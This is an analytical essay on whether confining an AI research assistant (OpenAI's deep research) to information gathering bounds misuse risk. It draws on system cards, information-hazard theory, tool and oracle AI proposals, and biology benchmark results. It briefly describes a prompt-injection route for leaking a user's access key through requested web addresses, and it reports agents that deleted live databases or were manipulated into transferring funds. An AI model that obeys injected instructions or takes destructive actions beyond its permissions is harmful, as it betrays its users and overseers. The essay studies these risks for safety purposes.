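# Why confining AI to information gathering does not bound misuse risk

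## What a research assistant does and what confinement leaves out

A deep research assistant is an AI system that searches many sources over several steps and writes a cited report for its user. OpenAI added one, called "deep research", to its chatbot ChatGPT in February 2025, and has published enough about it to make it a good example. The product does not buy, send or operate anything.

Designers can deliberately confine an AI system to information gathering, so that it may search, read, calculate and report but may not change anything outside the conversation. This limit is appealing for safety because it prevents the system from hurting anyone through its own actions. But a person who reads the system's report can still act on it. Whether the limit also caps the harm that person could do on purpose with the report is a separate question, and it is easy to answer too quickly in either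 direction.

### One request from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, the launch post of 2 February 2025, includes a personalised report on the best commuter bike among its sample requests. Suppose a user asks for one, mentions a steep hill on her way to work, and attaches a spreadsheet of her bus fares. A sidebar shows the steps and the sources. A run takes 5 to 30 minutes, and she gets a notification when it ends, so she doesn't need to watch.

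The model begins by planning its research, for example to look up reviews of electric and ordinary bikes, then prices, then upkeep. It runs searches, opens pages, scrolls through them and extracts relevant information from text, images and PDFs. It revises the plan as it learns more. If it finds that the manufacturer has recalled the most promising bike, it backtracks and searches for others. OpenAI trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is adjusted according to its scores. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some of the training tasks had a known right answer, others were open-ended, and another model graded both kinds.

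When no page contains the answer, the assistant can write and run short Python programs to calculate it. For the commuter, it might compare five years of bus fares with the price and upkeep of three bikes and draw a graph. OpenAI's examples are the share of gold medals that Sweden won at the 2012 Olympics and the average July rainfall across three American states. Finally, the assistant writes the report, with citations that point to particular sentences or passages so that the user can check them.

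In early 2025, OpenAI reported that experts in various fields judged the product to have automated several hours of difficult manual investigation, and that its success rate on expert-level tasks rose as it was allowed to browse more. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain its claims were. The company expected these faults to shrink quickly.

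### What the product could not do

Deep research gives the commuter a report but does not buy the bicycle. At launch, OpenAI contrasted it with Operator, another of its products, which "can take real-world action". Silicon UK's *OpenAI Launches Research Analysis AI Agent* gives examples of those actions, such as booking flights, planning grocery orders and completing purchases with minimal supervision.

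Deep research had no such outlet, partly because its developers ran its Python tool in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. A program could calculate what a bike costs over five years but could not contact a shop's server.

OpenAI also barred the model from constructing or visiting arbitrary web addresses, because requesting a page can also send data. An address can contain data, and whoever runs a site can see the full address of each page a visitor requests. OpenAI was worried about theft through prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page in the hope that a model will follow them. A model that did so might leak an access key from the user's conversation by including it in an address it requests.

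These restrictions protect outside computers from the model's code and keep outsiders from getting the user's secrets, but they do not affect what the user does with the finished report.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from 1, where the human gets no help, to 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the human.

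One of their examples is the ground proximity warning system in aircraft, which raises an alarm when it senses that the plane is flying towards the ground. The pilot then pulls up. A later tool, REsCUE, divides the work even more unevenly. It picks out unusual cues from a person in an executive coaching session, and the coach alone works out what a cue means and what to ask next. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), which introduces REsCUE, places it at level 10 for acquisition and analysis and at level 1 for decision and action.

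Deep research follows roughly the same pattern. Acquisition and analysis are near the top of the scale, because the user can leave the room while they happen, and action is at the bottom. Decision is harder to place than in the coaching case, because level 4 is a computer that suggests one alternative, and a user who asks for the *best* commuter bike is asking for that. She still makes the choice, but she may start from a recommendation with reasons.

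In the abstract of the 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This fits the commuter, who used to spend an evening reading reviews and now only has to judge a report and go to a shop.

### Research products in 2026

The standalone research assistant has since become one feature of a larger product. In July 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an "agent mode" that combined deep research with a visual browser, and in February 2026 it let users connect deep research to outside apps and restrict its searches to sites they trust.

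The limit on action remained after these changes, at least within deep research itself. By default the tool draws on the public web and uploaded files, and it can also use "read actions" from connected apps such as a user's document store, according to OpenAI's 2026 help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In an earlier version of the page, OpenAI explicitly ruled out write actions. Elsewhere in ChatGPT, connected apps can also create and update information, in some cases after the user approves the step, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

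A subscriber can research something in one mode and have software act on it in another mode of the same product, so confinement now applies to a mode rather than to the whole product. This makes the confined assistant the most favourable case for the view that confinement limits misuse. If confinement doesn't limit misuse there, it is unlikely to do so in a product that combines research with action.

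### Misuse, uplift and bounds

A report on bicycles can go wrong even when the user wants an accurate one. The model might accidentally invent a weight limit for a child seat, or a third party might interfere by prompt injection. OpenAI tested for prompt injection before release. In one test with images, the attack tried to make the model put a random location into its answer. It worked in 5 of 27 attempts (18.52%) on a version without the release safeguards and in 1 of 38 attempts (2.63%) on the released version.

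Misuse is harm that a user intends and brings about with a system's help, and it does not require a malfunction. A more accurate assistant causes fewer accidents but is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, also lists possible safeguards against malicious users separately from those against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue harmful ends of their own. Sandboxes, limited internet access and restricted permissions appear only in the list for misaligned models. For malicious users, the company relies on making the model refuse, monitoring how people use it, and controlling who gets access. Both lists are illustrative, so the omission proves little by itself, but it suggests that OpenAI sees confinement mainly as protection against misaligned models.

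Informational harm is harm to which a system contributes only through what it tells someone. Loss of privacy is a mild example. A person's address, hobbies, relatives and past activities may be scattered across a dozen sites, each detail fairly harmless on its own. OpenAI warned that deep research could make it easier to compile them into one account that somebody then misuses. In a more serious example from testing, an outside tester used the product, which only had to search and report, to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a record of promoting violence.

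An answer that helps a malicious person doesn't always add to the danger, since the person might have found it anyway. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system over what the same person could do with other resources, usually the internet. For example, if 50 out of 100 people assemble a rideable flat-pack bicycle using a search engine, and 60 out of 100 similar people do so using a research assistant, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.2.

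An assistant's measured uplift depends heavily on what it is compared with. In 2023 OpenAI measured help with weapons against textbooks and search engines. Its 2025 framework instead uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An assistant giving the same help will tend to show less uplift over the internet of 2026, where AI answers are widespread, than over the internet of 2021.

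A bound on misuse risk is an upper limit that holds whoever the user is and whatever they do with the output, just as a speed governor limits a lorry's speed whoever is driving. Low uplift is weaker, because it is only a reason to expect less harm. Confinement does bound one kind of harm. As long as the restrictions hold, the system does no harm through its own purchases, messages or commands, for any user.

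The disputed question is whether withholding the action stage limits the harm a user can do with the system's help, and whether that limit is low enough to matter. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a limit far above that level would not be reassuring. Even if confinement sets no limit, it could still be useful by making misuse rarer or more laborious.

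### System cards and OpenAI's four levels

Much of the evidence on this comes from system cards, which are developers' public reports on the capabilities, risks and safeguards of their released systems. These are self-assessments, although OpenAI also brought in outside red teamers, who try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix it. OpenAI published the card for deep research on 25 February 2025, a little over three weeks after the launch and on the day it opened the product to many more subscribers.

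The ratings in the card follow the first edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four levels, and the CBRN levels matter most for a system that only provides information.

| Level | What the level meant for CBRN threats |
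|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts in creating a known threat |
| High | Help that lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets anyone with basic training create a threat |
| Critical | Help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or lets anyone create a known one; or a model that, once connected to equipment, completes the whole process without a human |

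To place a model on the scale, OpenAI tested more than one version of it, including a pre-mitigation version without the released product's safety training. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, used the results as indicators when it decided the level. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. Deep research scored Medium in all four categories. OpenAI added that such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more.

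OpenAI dropped Low and Medium from that scale in the April 2025 edition of its framework, saying they had played no operational part in its work. The upper levels stayed in use. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the whole framework was under revision. A Medium rating from February 2025 therefore has to be read against the definitions in use at the time.

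Those definitions differ greatly by category in how much they depend on a model taking action. In cybersecurity, High and Critical depend largely on work that a model completes without human intervention, and autonomy is about acting by definition. In the CBRN category, Low, Medium, High and two of the three routes to Critical measure help that a person receives, while the other route requires a machine that carries out the work. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and the definitions are not evidence that any system would give that much help. But under them, a system that only answered questions could be rated Critical in the CBRN category.

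## The argument: the user supplies the missing action

OpenAI could write a Critical level for a system that only answers questions because it expected that a person might do the rest. The argument that confinement does not bound misuse risk turns this expectation into a general claim:

1. Deliberate harm needs all four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action), but they need not all come from one party.
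2. Confinement restricts the system and not its user.
3. If missing knowledge is what stops a willing user, supplying that knowledge raises the chance of harm.
4. So a limit on the system's actions sets no upper limit on the harm a user can do with its help.

A burglar is more likely to succeed if he knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Information Hazards* (2011). Suppose he learns this from an AI research assistant that has pieced it together from public posts. The assistant has acquired and analysed the information, and may have recommended a house, before the burglar breaks in. How much he can steal depends on what the house contains, and the assistant's inability to break in doesn't lower that amount.

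### Testing the premises

The premise that different parties can carry out different stages is hard to deny, partly because the people most hopeful about non-acting AI rely on it too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it, and describes how it could speed up research. The system would form several competing theories and propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. Humans would perform the experiments, the results would go back into the system, and the cycle would repeat. There is no obvious reason why leaving the action stage to people would work for developing a cure but not a weapon.

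A researcher looking for a cure has the support of colleagues, funders and the law, while someone building a weapon has to hide from all of them. That is a real obstacle to misuse, but it would exist whether or not the system was confined to gathering information.

The premise that confinement does not restrict the user is true by definition, since confinement limits only what the *system* may change. The premise assumes that a person reads the output. Bostrom excludes from his subject the harm caused by words used as commands, such as a dictator's "Invade that country!" If an assistant's reports went straight to a machine that obeyed them, the assistant would be giving commands of this sort, and it would be odd to call it confined.

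Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn their non-acting system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do towards some goal, doing it and reporting what happened. The user then does little more than carry out the system's instructions, but can still get tired, get caught or decide to stop.

Most of the uncertainty is in the premise about missing knowledge. Let *k* be the chance that a willing person gets the knowledge he needs, and *d* the chance that he carries out the plan once he has it. His chance of success is *k* × *d*. If an assistant raises *k* to *k*′, the person's chance of success rises by (*k*′ − *k*) × *d*.

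Say, with invented numbers, that the assistant raises *k* from 0.2 to 0.6. For a capable person with *d* = 0.5, the chance of success goes from 10% to 30%. For a hapless one with *d* = 0.01, it goes from 0.2% to 0.6%. Both now have three times the chance they had before, but the capable person has gained 20 percentage points and the hapless one 0.4. The gain is nil if *k* was already 1 or if *d* is 0. (The model is crude. A good explanation can also raise *d*, because someone who understands a task makes fewer mistakes in doing it.)

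The premise is almost trivially true as a conditional, but whether its condition is ever met is an empirical question. There must be people who want to do severe harm and lack little besides knowledge, and the assistant must give them knowledge they would not have got some other way. Neither is obvious. Perhaps people with the money and the will to do something terrible can already hire experts, and those who can't hire experts also lack everything else they would need.

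The conclusion follows because a bound has to hold for every user, so it fails if even one kind of user is willing and able to act, lacks only knowledge, and could do great harm with it. The argument gives no reason to think such people are common. Someone could accept all four lines and still think the danger is negligible for some reason other than confinement.

### Information hazards

Discussions of this kind of harm usually use Bostrom's term "information hazard". He defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". Misuse of a research assistant is the second kind, with the user as the agent.

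He sorts the hazards both by how the information travels and by the effect it has. Three of his modes of transfer matter for a research assistant:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific data, such as a blueprint.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, without the details. A suitably prepared person can work out the details alone, and sometimes it helps just to learn that a thing is possible.
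- An **attention hazard** comes from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already known.

The relevant effect is the enemy hazard, in which an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information and so poses a greater threat.

An assistant can create a data hazard by finding a particular document, an idea hazard by suggesting an approach, and an attention hazard just by ranking. A search engine ranks pages by how well they match a query, but an assistant's report can rank the options themselves, as it does for the commuter who asks for the best bike.

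Bostrom's definition covers only true information. It excludes false claims that an assistant makes up, which might protect people by misleading a malicious user, or might cause an accident. He says he is cataloguing possible harms, without assessing how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology helps explain how an answer could contribute to harm, but it isn't evidence that answers often do.

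### The objection that everything is already public

By default, deep research reads the public web and cites the passages it relies on. Some object that it therefore can't tell a malicious user anything he couldn't have read for himself. This objection has some force, because the uplift is close to zero when the answer is on the first page of ordinary search results or when the user is an expert who has already read the literature.

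Bostrom thinks further discussion of an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public, because discussion can draw attention to it. There are countless ways to do harm, he writes, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding out which would serve him best, and anyone who points him to a few potent ones makes the search much easier.

This is a good reply for a user who doesn't know what to look for, but it is weaker for one who arrives with a precise question, because he has already worked that out.

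For him the reply has to rest on other work that the assistant does. It can find a passage deep inside a document that few people have opened. It can select correct accounts from among the wrong ones on the public web, which a novice often can't do. It can combine details that are of little use separately, such as the scattered personal facts that OpenAI warned about. It can also correct a user who has misunderstood its report, which a library book can't do. He can ask a follow-up question and may get an answer fitted to his mistake.

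Organizing public material is also most of what honest customers pay for. Experts told OpenAI that deep research had saved them hours of difficult investigation, and presumably most of what they got was public material in a better order. The product would have few subscribers if that work had no value.

But saving someone time doesn't necessarily give him a new ability. Someone prepared to spend a year on an attack won't abandon it over a few evenings of reading. The hours saved matter only if he would have failed at the search on his own, because he would have given up, chosen the wrong account, or never noticed his error. Selecting the right account and correcting errors therefore matter more than finding information, and OpenAI acknowledged that the product was weak at selecting when it launched.

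Both sides can accept all of this and still disagree about how much the assistant adds for a given user and task. Researchers can try to measure that amount.

Bostrom argues that hiding the material can backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

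### Tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI

Some well-known AI safety proposals rely heavily on preventing the AI from acting. They are sometimes taken to support the view that an AI that only informs people is safe in general, so their exact claims are worth checking.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a charity worried about superintelligent machines. He thought it had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore.

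In Karnofsky's scheme, agents and tools both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An agent then executes *A*, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including *A*, its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky allowed that a tool might collect more data through a fixed set of simple, safe actions, such as queries to a Google service. Deep research is fairly close to this, although its searches range more widely than he seems to have had in mind.

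Karnofsky thought that a tool would be "far more safe" than an agent because it has no goal of its own, and so no reason to trick anyone. His argument is about deception and loss of control. In making it, he did not claim that tools would be safe in the hands of someone who wants a harmful answer. He discussed human ambition only when replying to people who say that somebody will build an agent anyway in a race for power. He wrote that the right response to that risk is security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

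In an example from a later post, *Tools versus agents*, someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. If the AI is a tool, the user chooses between them. A decent user rejects the first plan, which is exactly the protection Karnofsky wanted, but a malicious user can choose it.

An "oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed the idea in a 2012 paper, which Karnofsky read as about an agent trapped in a box to protect people from it. Bengio and colleagues cite the same paper when they warn that agency might emerge unexpectedly in a system meant only to answer. They also observe that an oracle's answers affect the world because they inform its users, "who do act in the world". That is almost the first premise of the misuse argument, but they use it to raise a different worry,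 that an oracle that sought to be accurate in the long run might give answers that made the world more predictable.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several worries of this kind, then notes a separate problem: people can misuse even a safe and successfully boxed oracle or tool.

Scientist AI is the most developed of the three proposals. It would have a model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that answers questions, and both would give uncertainty estimates. Bengio and colleagues consider understanding intrinsically safer than acting, but they write that their design is intended to prevent accidental loss of control and that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse".

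The measures Bengio and colleagues have in mind are technical guardrails, security around the use of the system, and law. One guardrail would generate plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed output breaks at least one of them, and reject the output if that probability is too high. In another, a second copy of the system would judge whether revealing an answer might cause harm. Both would limit what the system tells people, in addition to the limit on what it does. Bengio and colleagues list misuse by malicious actors among the dangers of unchecked agency, so they probably expect a non-acting system to make some kinds of misuse harder, but they don't rely on it to do so.

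### Autonomy scales as guides to risk

Readers of a scale that ranks systems by autonomy may similarly infer that a system low on the scale is low in risk. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) come closest to saying this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, where they argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control to an AI agent. Their scale has five levels, from a simple processor, whose output doesn't affect how the program runs, to a fully autonomous agent, which creates and executes new code.

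Mitchell and colleagues judged how the risk to each of several values changes with the level of autonomy. Risks to safety, privacy and security grow as autonomy rises. Other risks come partly from the underlying model and are present at every level. One of these is the risk to truthfulness, which includes false information tailored to particular people in order to scam them, so they recognise at least one deliberate harm that words alone can do. They conclude that systems under some human control have "a more favorable risk-benefit profile", but this is a comparison and doesn't set an upper limit on the risk.

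The scale is also a poor measure of misuse risk because it tracks how much control the user gives up, and a malicious user who only asks questions and takes every action himself gives up very little.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) describes six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. Using a search engine to look something up is an example of Level 1. Relying on a language model to summarise documents is an example of Level 2, where the AI has a substantive role but only when a human calls on it. Deep research seems to belong at about Level 2. The paper lists over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation as example risks at Level 2, and misalignment and concentration of power at Level 5, but it doesn't list weapons at any level.

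But Morris and colleagues discuss misuse elsewhere in the paper, when they discuss capability. They think that risks from systems less capable than what they call "Expert AGI" probably stem more from human actions, including malicious misuse. They mention advanced biochemistry as a potentially dangerous ability that developers might test for. They also write that a system's interface, task, scenario and end-user substantially affect risk. On their account, one can infer little about misuse from a low level of autonomy without also knowing how capable the system is and who is using it.

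Autonomy scales may generally leave out the user's purpose. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides them into those that measure how the agent performs tasks, those that describe the agent's role and those that describe the user's role, with no category for the user's purpose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which implies that a designer can reduce an agent's autonomy without reducing its knowledge.

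The scales may still be a sensible guide for organisations worried about what their own software might do by accident. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is for agents that an organisation has built itself, and it requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. In a worked example about a "Researcher" system, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) rates the impact of weak tool authentication at 1 out of 5 because the system takes no privileged actions. A company that offers a research assistant to the public also has to consider what strangers might use it for.

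*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns how a human and an agent share control and review, from agency, which concerns the system's operational reach. Other scales tend to combine the two. Deep research has a good deal of autonomy, since it works unattended for up to half an hour, but very little agency. The paper also treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who approves it. By that standard, giving someone information is about as irreversible as an action can be, because they can't be made to unlearn it.

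### What confinement does limit

Confinement is still useful. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Stein writes that agents without action tools are "limited in their direct impact", and a misaligned agent restricted to reasoning tools can deceive its user but can't act itself. The benefits of confinement are clearest for three kinds of harm.

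One risk of letting an agent act is an unwanted purchase or message. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, and that agents with broad access could delete files, spend money from stored credit cards or impersonate their users on social media. Stein cites incidents in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein also reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent can follow a malicious instruction to send money only if it has a tool for sending money.

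Confinement also prevents an AI from causing damage unless a person acts, because a confined assistant stops once it has written its report. An ill-intentioned person can set many agents with action tools to work at once, but would have to work through a stack of reports from a confined assistant themselves.

The remaining kind of harm depends on machine speed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that meaningful oversight of each decision becomes impossible when an agent acts that fast. Stein discusses a possible "bank run" in which many financial agents withdraw money at once, and a flood of automated calls to emergency lines, but describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. A person making withdrawals or calls by hand could not do the same, so confining AI to information gathering offers some protection. That protection is incomplete, because a report can contain a program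 that its reader can run.

Confining the assistant to information gathering reduces misuse risk because the user has to do the rest of the work. Some users will lack the time or the nerve, and others will leave traces that the police can follow, so fewer people will try and fewer will succeed. In the formula above, *d* is lower for a confined assistant than for one that could also help carry out the act.

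Confining an AI to information gathering makes harm less frequent but does not bound it, because the worst that a capable user could do stays the same. Similarly, a hardware shop that stops making deliveries will sell less, but a customer with a van can still take home anything in stock.

The value of the reduction depends on the harm. Many people attempt petty fraud and each success does limited damage, so halving the number of successes roughly halves the damage. Halving the chance of a harm that causes thousands of deaths is also well worth doing, but a single success would be a catastrophe, and a developer who wanted to rule it out would need more than confinement.

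The reduction also applies only to systems that remain confined, and the trend is in the other direction. Action tools grew from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, by Stein's estimate. (Stein counted downloads, and could not observe whether anyone went on to use the tools.)

### What would make the argument fail

The argument would fail if the assistant supplied no knowledge that users couldn't get from ordinary search. If trials on realistic tasks found that people with a research assistant did no better than similar people with a search engine, misusing the assistant would be no more dangerous than misusing the internet. But confinement would not be the reason, and the result might not hold for later models.

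The other way is a barrier that knowledge cannot lower. A person may know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it, because he can't get the materials, equipment or money, or because the work takes skill that people acquire only with practice. Practical laboratory skill is the usual candidate for a barrier of the second kind. OpenAI rated the nuclear risk from deep research as low, possibly because the barrier there is largely material.

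In this second case, confinement would deserve some of the credit. If the hard part of causing severe harm is carrying it out, a system that can't act doesn't provide the help a malicious user needs. A system that could run equipment or pay for services might lower that barrier, but one that only writes reports would not. This seems to be the best argument that confinement limits misuse, and it could well be right for most users in some fields. Confinement still would not bound the risk, because a trained specialist who has a laboratory and lacks only one piece of knowledge does not face the same barrier.

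## How OpenAI rated deep research

In the system card of 25 February 2025, OpenAI reported that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, so it rated the product Medium in the biological category under the rules in force at the time. Such experts are much like a specialist who has a laboratory but lacks one piece of knowledge. OpenAI also rated deep research Medium overall and in the other three categories. It had never before rated a model Medium in cybersecurity.

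OpenAI concluded that its own assistant, which could only search, calculate and report, gave experts meaningful help towards a biological weapon. How reliable that conclusion is depends on the tests behind it.

### A late card in two versions

Deep research launched on 2 February without a system card. The next day OpenAI wrote in a note added to its launch post that it had tested the early version of o3 that powers the product and had found Medium risk. It said it would publish the details when it opened the product to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan.

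*We're in Deep Research*, an essay from the days after the launch, argued that OpenAI's delay in publishing safety information went against the spirit of promises AI companies had made to governments. OpenAI responded that it tests for safety before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to publish only when a model reaches Plus users, free users or outside developers. At launch, only Pro subscribers had access, for $200 a month. The essay countered that anyone could pay the $200. That seems right for misuse, since the price would deter casual users more than people determined to do harm. Two months later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) mentioned the delay as a precedent for Google's failure to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

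The delay doesn't change the scores, but for three weeks the public had only the word "Medium" to go on.

The web version of the card can also mislead readers. It leaves out most of the test results in the PDF, and its first table seems to belong to another document. Both versions introduce this table as a list of risks and mitigations. The PDF's table covers six risks, from prompt injection to hallucination, but the web version's table gives capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and "AI self-improvement".

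Those thresholds match the ones OpenAI adopted on 15 April 2025, seven weeks after it published the card. In February, self-improvement was still part of the model autonomy category, and OpenAI later described the o3 and o4-mini system card as the first under the new framework. Someone probably inserted the wrong table when the card moved to the web. A reader who relied on that table would think OpenAI had judged deep research by rules it hadn't yet published.

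### Six tests in biology

OpenAI focused on biological and chemical threats because it considered them the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry. It tested the released version of deep research and a pre-mitigation version, with and without web access, and reported results on six main sets of questions.

| Test | Format | Deep research | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers | Pre-mitigation, no browsing: above 20% in every category. Released: 0% on the physical steps | None reported |
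| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions | Pre-mitigation: 62%. Released: 55%. Both with browsing | Above the average human score |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 short-answer questions | Above the expert baseline | Experts: 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions | Released: 28% with browsing, 27% without | Median expert: 42%. Expert consensus: 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 68% and 72%, depending on browsing | 80th-percentile expert: 63%. Expert consensus: 80% |
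| WMDP Biology | 1,520 multiple-choice questions | 90% with browsing | None reported |

The long-form questions deal most openly with weapons. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, to test whether a model could supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to release. Another model graded the answers against a rubric, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement.

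The lowest score in any category was above 20%. Some scores were presumably much higher, because OpenAI thought the test was approaching saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high for a test to tell them apart.

The released version scored zero because it had learned to refuse such requests, so its score does not show whether it knew the answers. How well such refusals hold up is a question about safeguards.

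The released version did answer the troubleshooting questions, and scored 55% on the virology set. The questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and asked what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, sometimes using images. A vaccine researcher runs into the same problems as someone who intends harm, so a developer can't train a model to refuse all such questions without making it useless to biologists. Safety training therefore lowered deep research's score on this test by only seven percentage points, while it reduced its score on the long-form test to zero.

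ProtocolQA gives the least alarming result. Each question takes a published laboratory protocol, introduces a serious error, describes what happens when someone follows it, and asks how to fix it. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, but OpenAI removed the options, which made the test harder and more realistic. For comparison, OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience take the test. Deep research did better than every other model OpenAI tested but still fell well short of the median scientist.

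BioLP-Bench appears to test much the same skill as ProtocolQA, but every model from o3-mini onwards beat the experts on it. OpenAI considered ProtocolQA more varied and better verified, and included BioLP-Bench for context. Still, it is uncomfortable that two tests of whether a model understands laboratory protocols give conflicting results on whether the model is better than an expert.

### Can a multiple-choice test measure tacit knowledge?

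Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing or from a colleague. If the hardest part of making a biological threat depends on it, a system that only provides information should be of limited use to a novice. So the tacit knowledge test may be the most important of the six.

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote these questions to be obscure to outsiders. A person could answer some of them only by knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors. Others concern problems familiar only to people who have tried the procedure. Nobody had published the questions, so the model could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

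OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing. It scored 68% in one condition and 72% in the other, slightly better than all other models. (The order of OpenAI's figures suggests 72% was without browsing, but OpenAI also says browsing added four points, which suggests 72% was with browsing.) Both scores are higher than an 80th-percentile expert's and lower than that of the experts' consensus answers.

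This is some evidence against the view that AI systems know only what is in textbooks. But a question with a written answer can test only know-how that someone can put into words. A cookery student may pick the right explanation for a collapsed soufflé from a list and still make one that collapses. The test question also states the problem to solve, whereas a novice at the bench may not notice that there is one.

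ProtocolQA removes one of these aids, the list of possible answers, and deep research did much worse on it. The questions differ in other ways too, so the format may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the high multiple-choice scores. The 90% on WMDP Biology is even weaker evidence, because the dataset is public, OpenAI treated it as contaminated, and o1 and o3-mini had already reached 86%.

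The scores also date from early 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 61% on another SecureBio test, about troubleshooting laboratory work with human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert on that test, even though the experts answered only questions tailored to their own fields. Scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the ProtocolQA result, in which the model trailed the experts, may well be out of date.

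### From scores to "on the cusp"

OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have warranted a High rating. It expected models to reach that level in the near future if progress continued at the same rate. The committee rated deep research Medium for now.

Biosecurity specialists from an outside company, Signature Science, tried to get the pre-mitigation version of deep research to come up with novel threats. They found it meaningfully better at this than o1. They thought o1 was good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect separate sources and apply the ideas in a new way. But none of the 31 scenarios analyzed reached High or Critical, and the model never produced an answer that the experts considered both novel and technically feasible.

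A different group had access to both the pre-mitigation and released versions. Based on the test results and limited time with the models, the group believed that the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat.

The experts' judgment is somewhat reassuring, because they know what the work involves beyond reading about it, and some of what they saw came from a version without the product's safety training. But it covers only whether the *average* novice would be *fully* enabled. Deep research could still considerably help a talented novice, or take an average one half of the way, and a bound on misuse risk would have to cover those people too.

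*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes the "on the cusp" sentence as part of a broader complaint that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe. The complaint seems fair here, because OpenAI compared deep research's biology scores with those of experts and earlier models but didn't say what score would have led it to rate the risk High. Readers can see that deep research beat most experts on one test and lost to the median expert on another, but they have to trust that the committee weighed these results sensibly. If it had rated the risk High even with safeguards in place, the release would have been blocked.

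An earlier essay, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, similarly asked what evidence OpenAI had that o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory skills, when the company was still developing a hands-on test. The main biology tests of deep research were also written questions.

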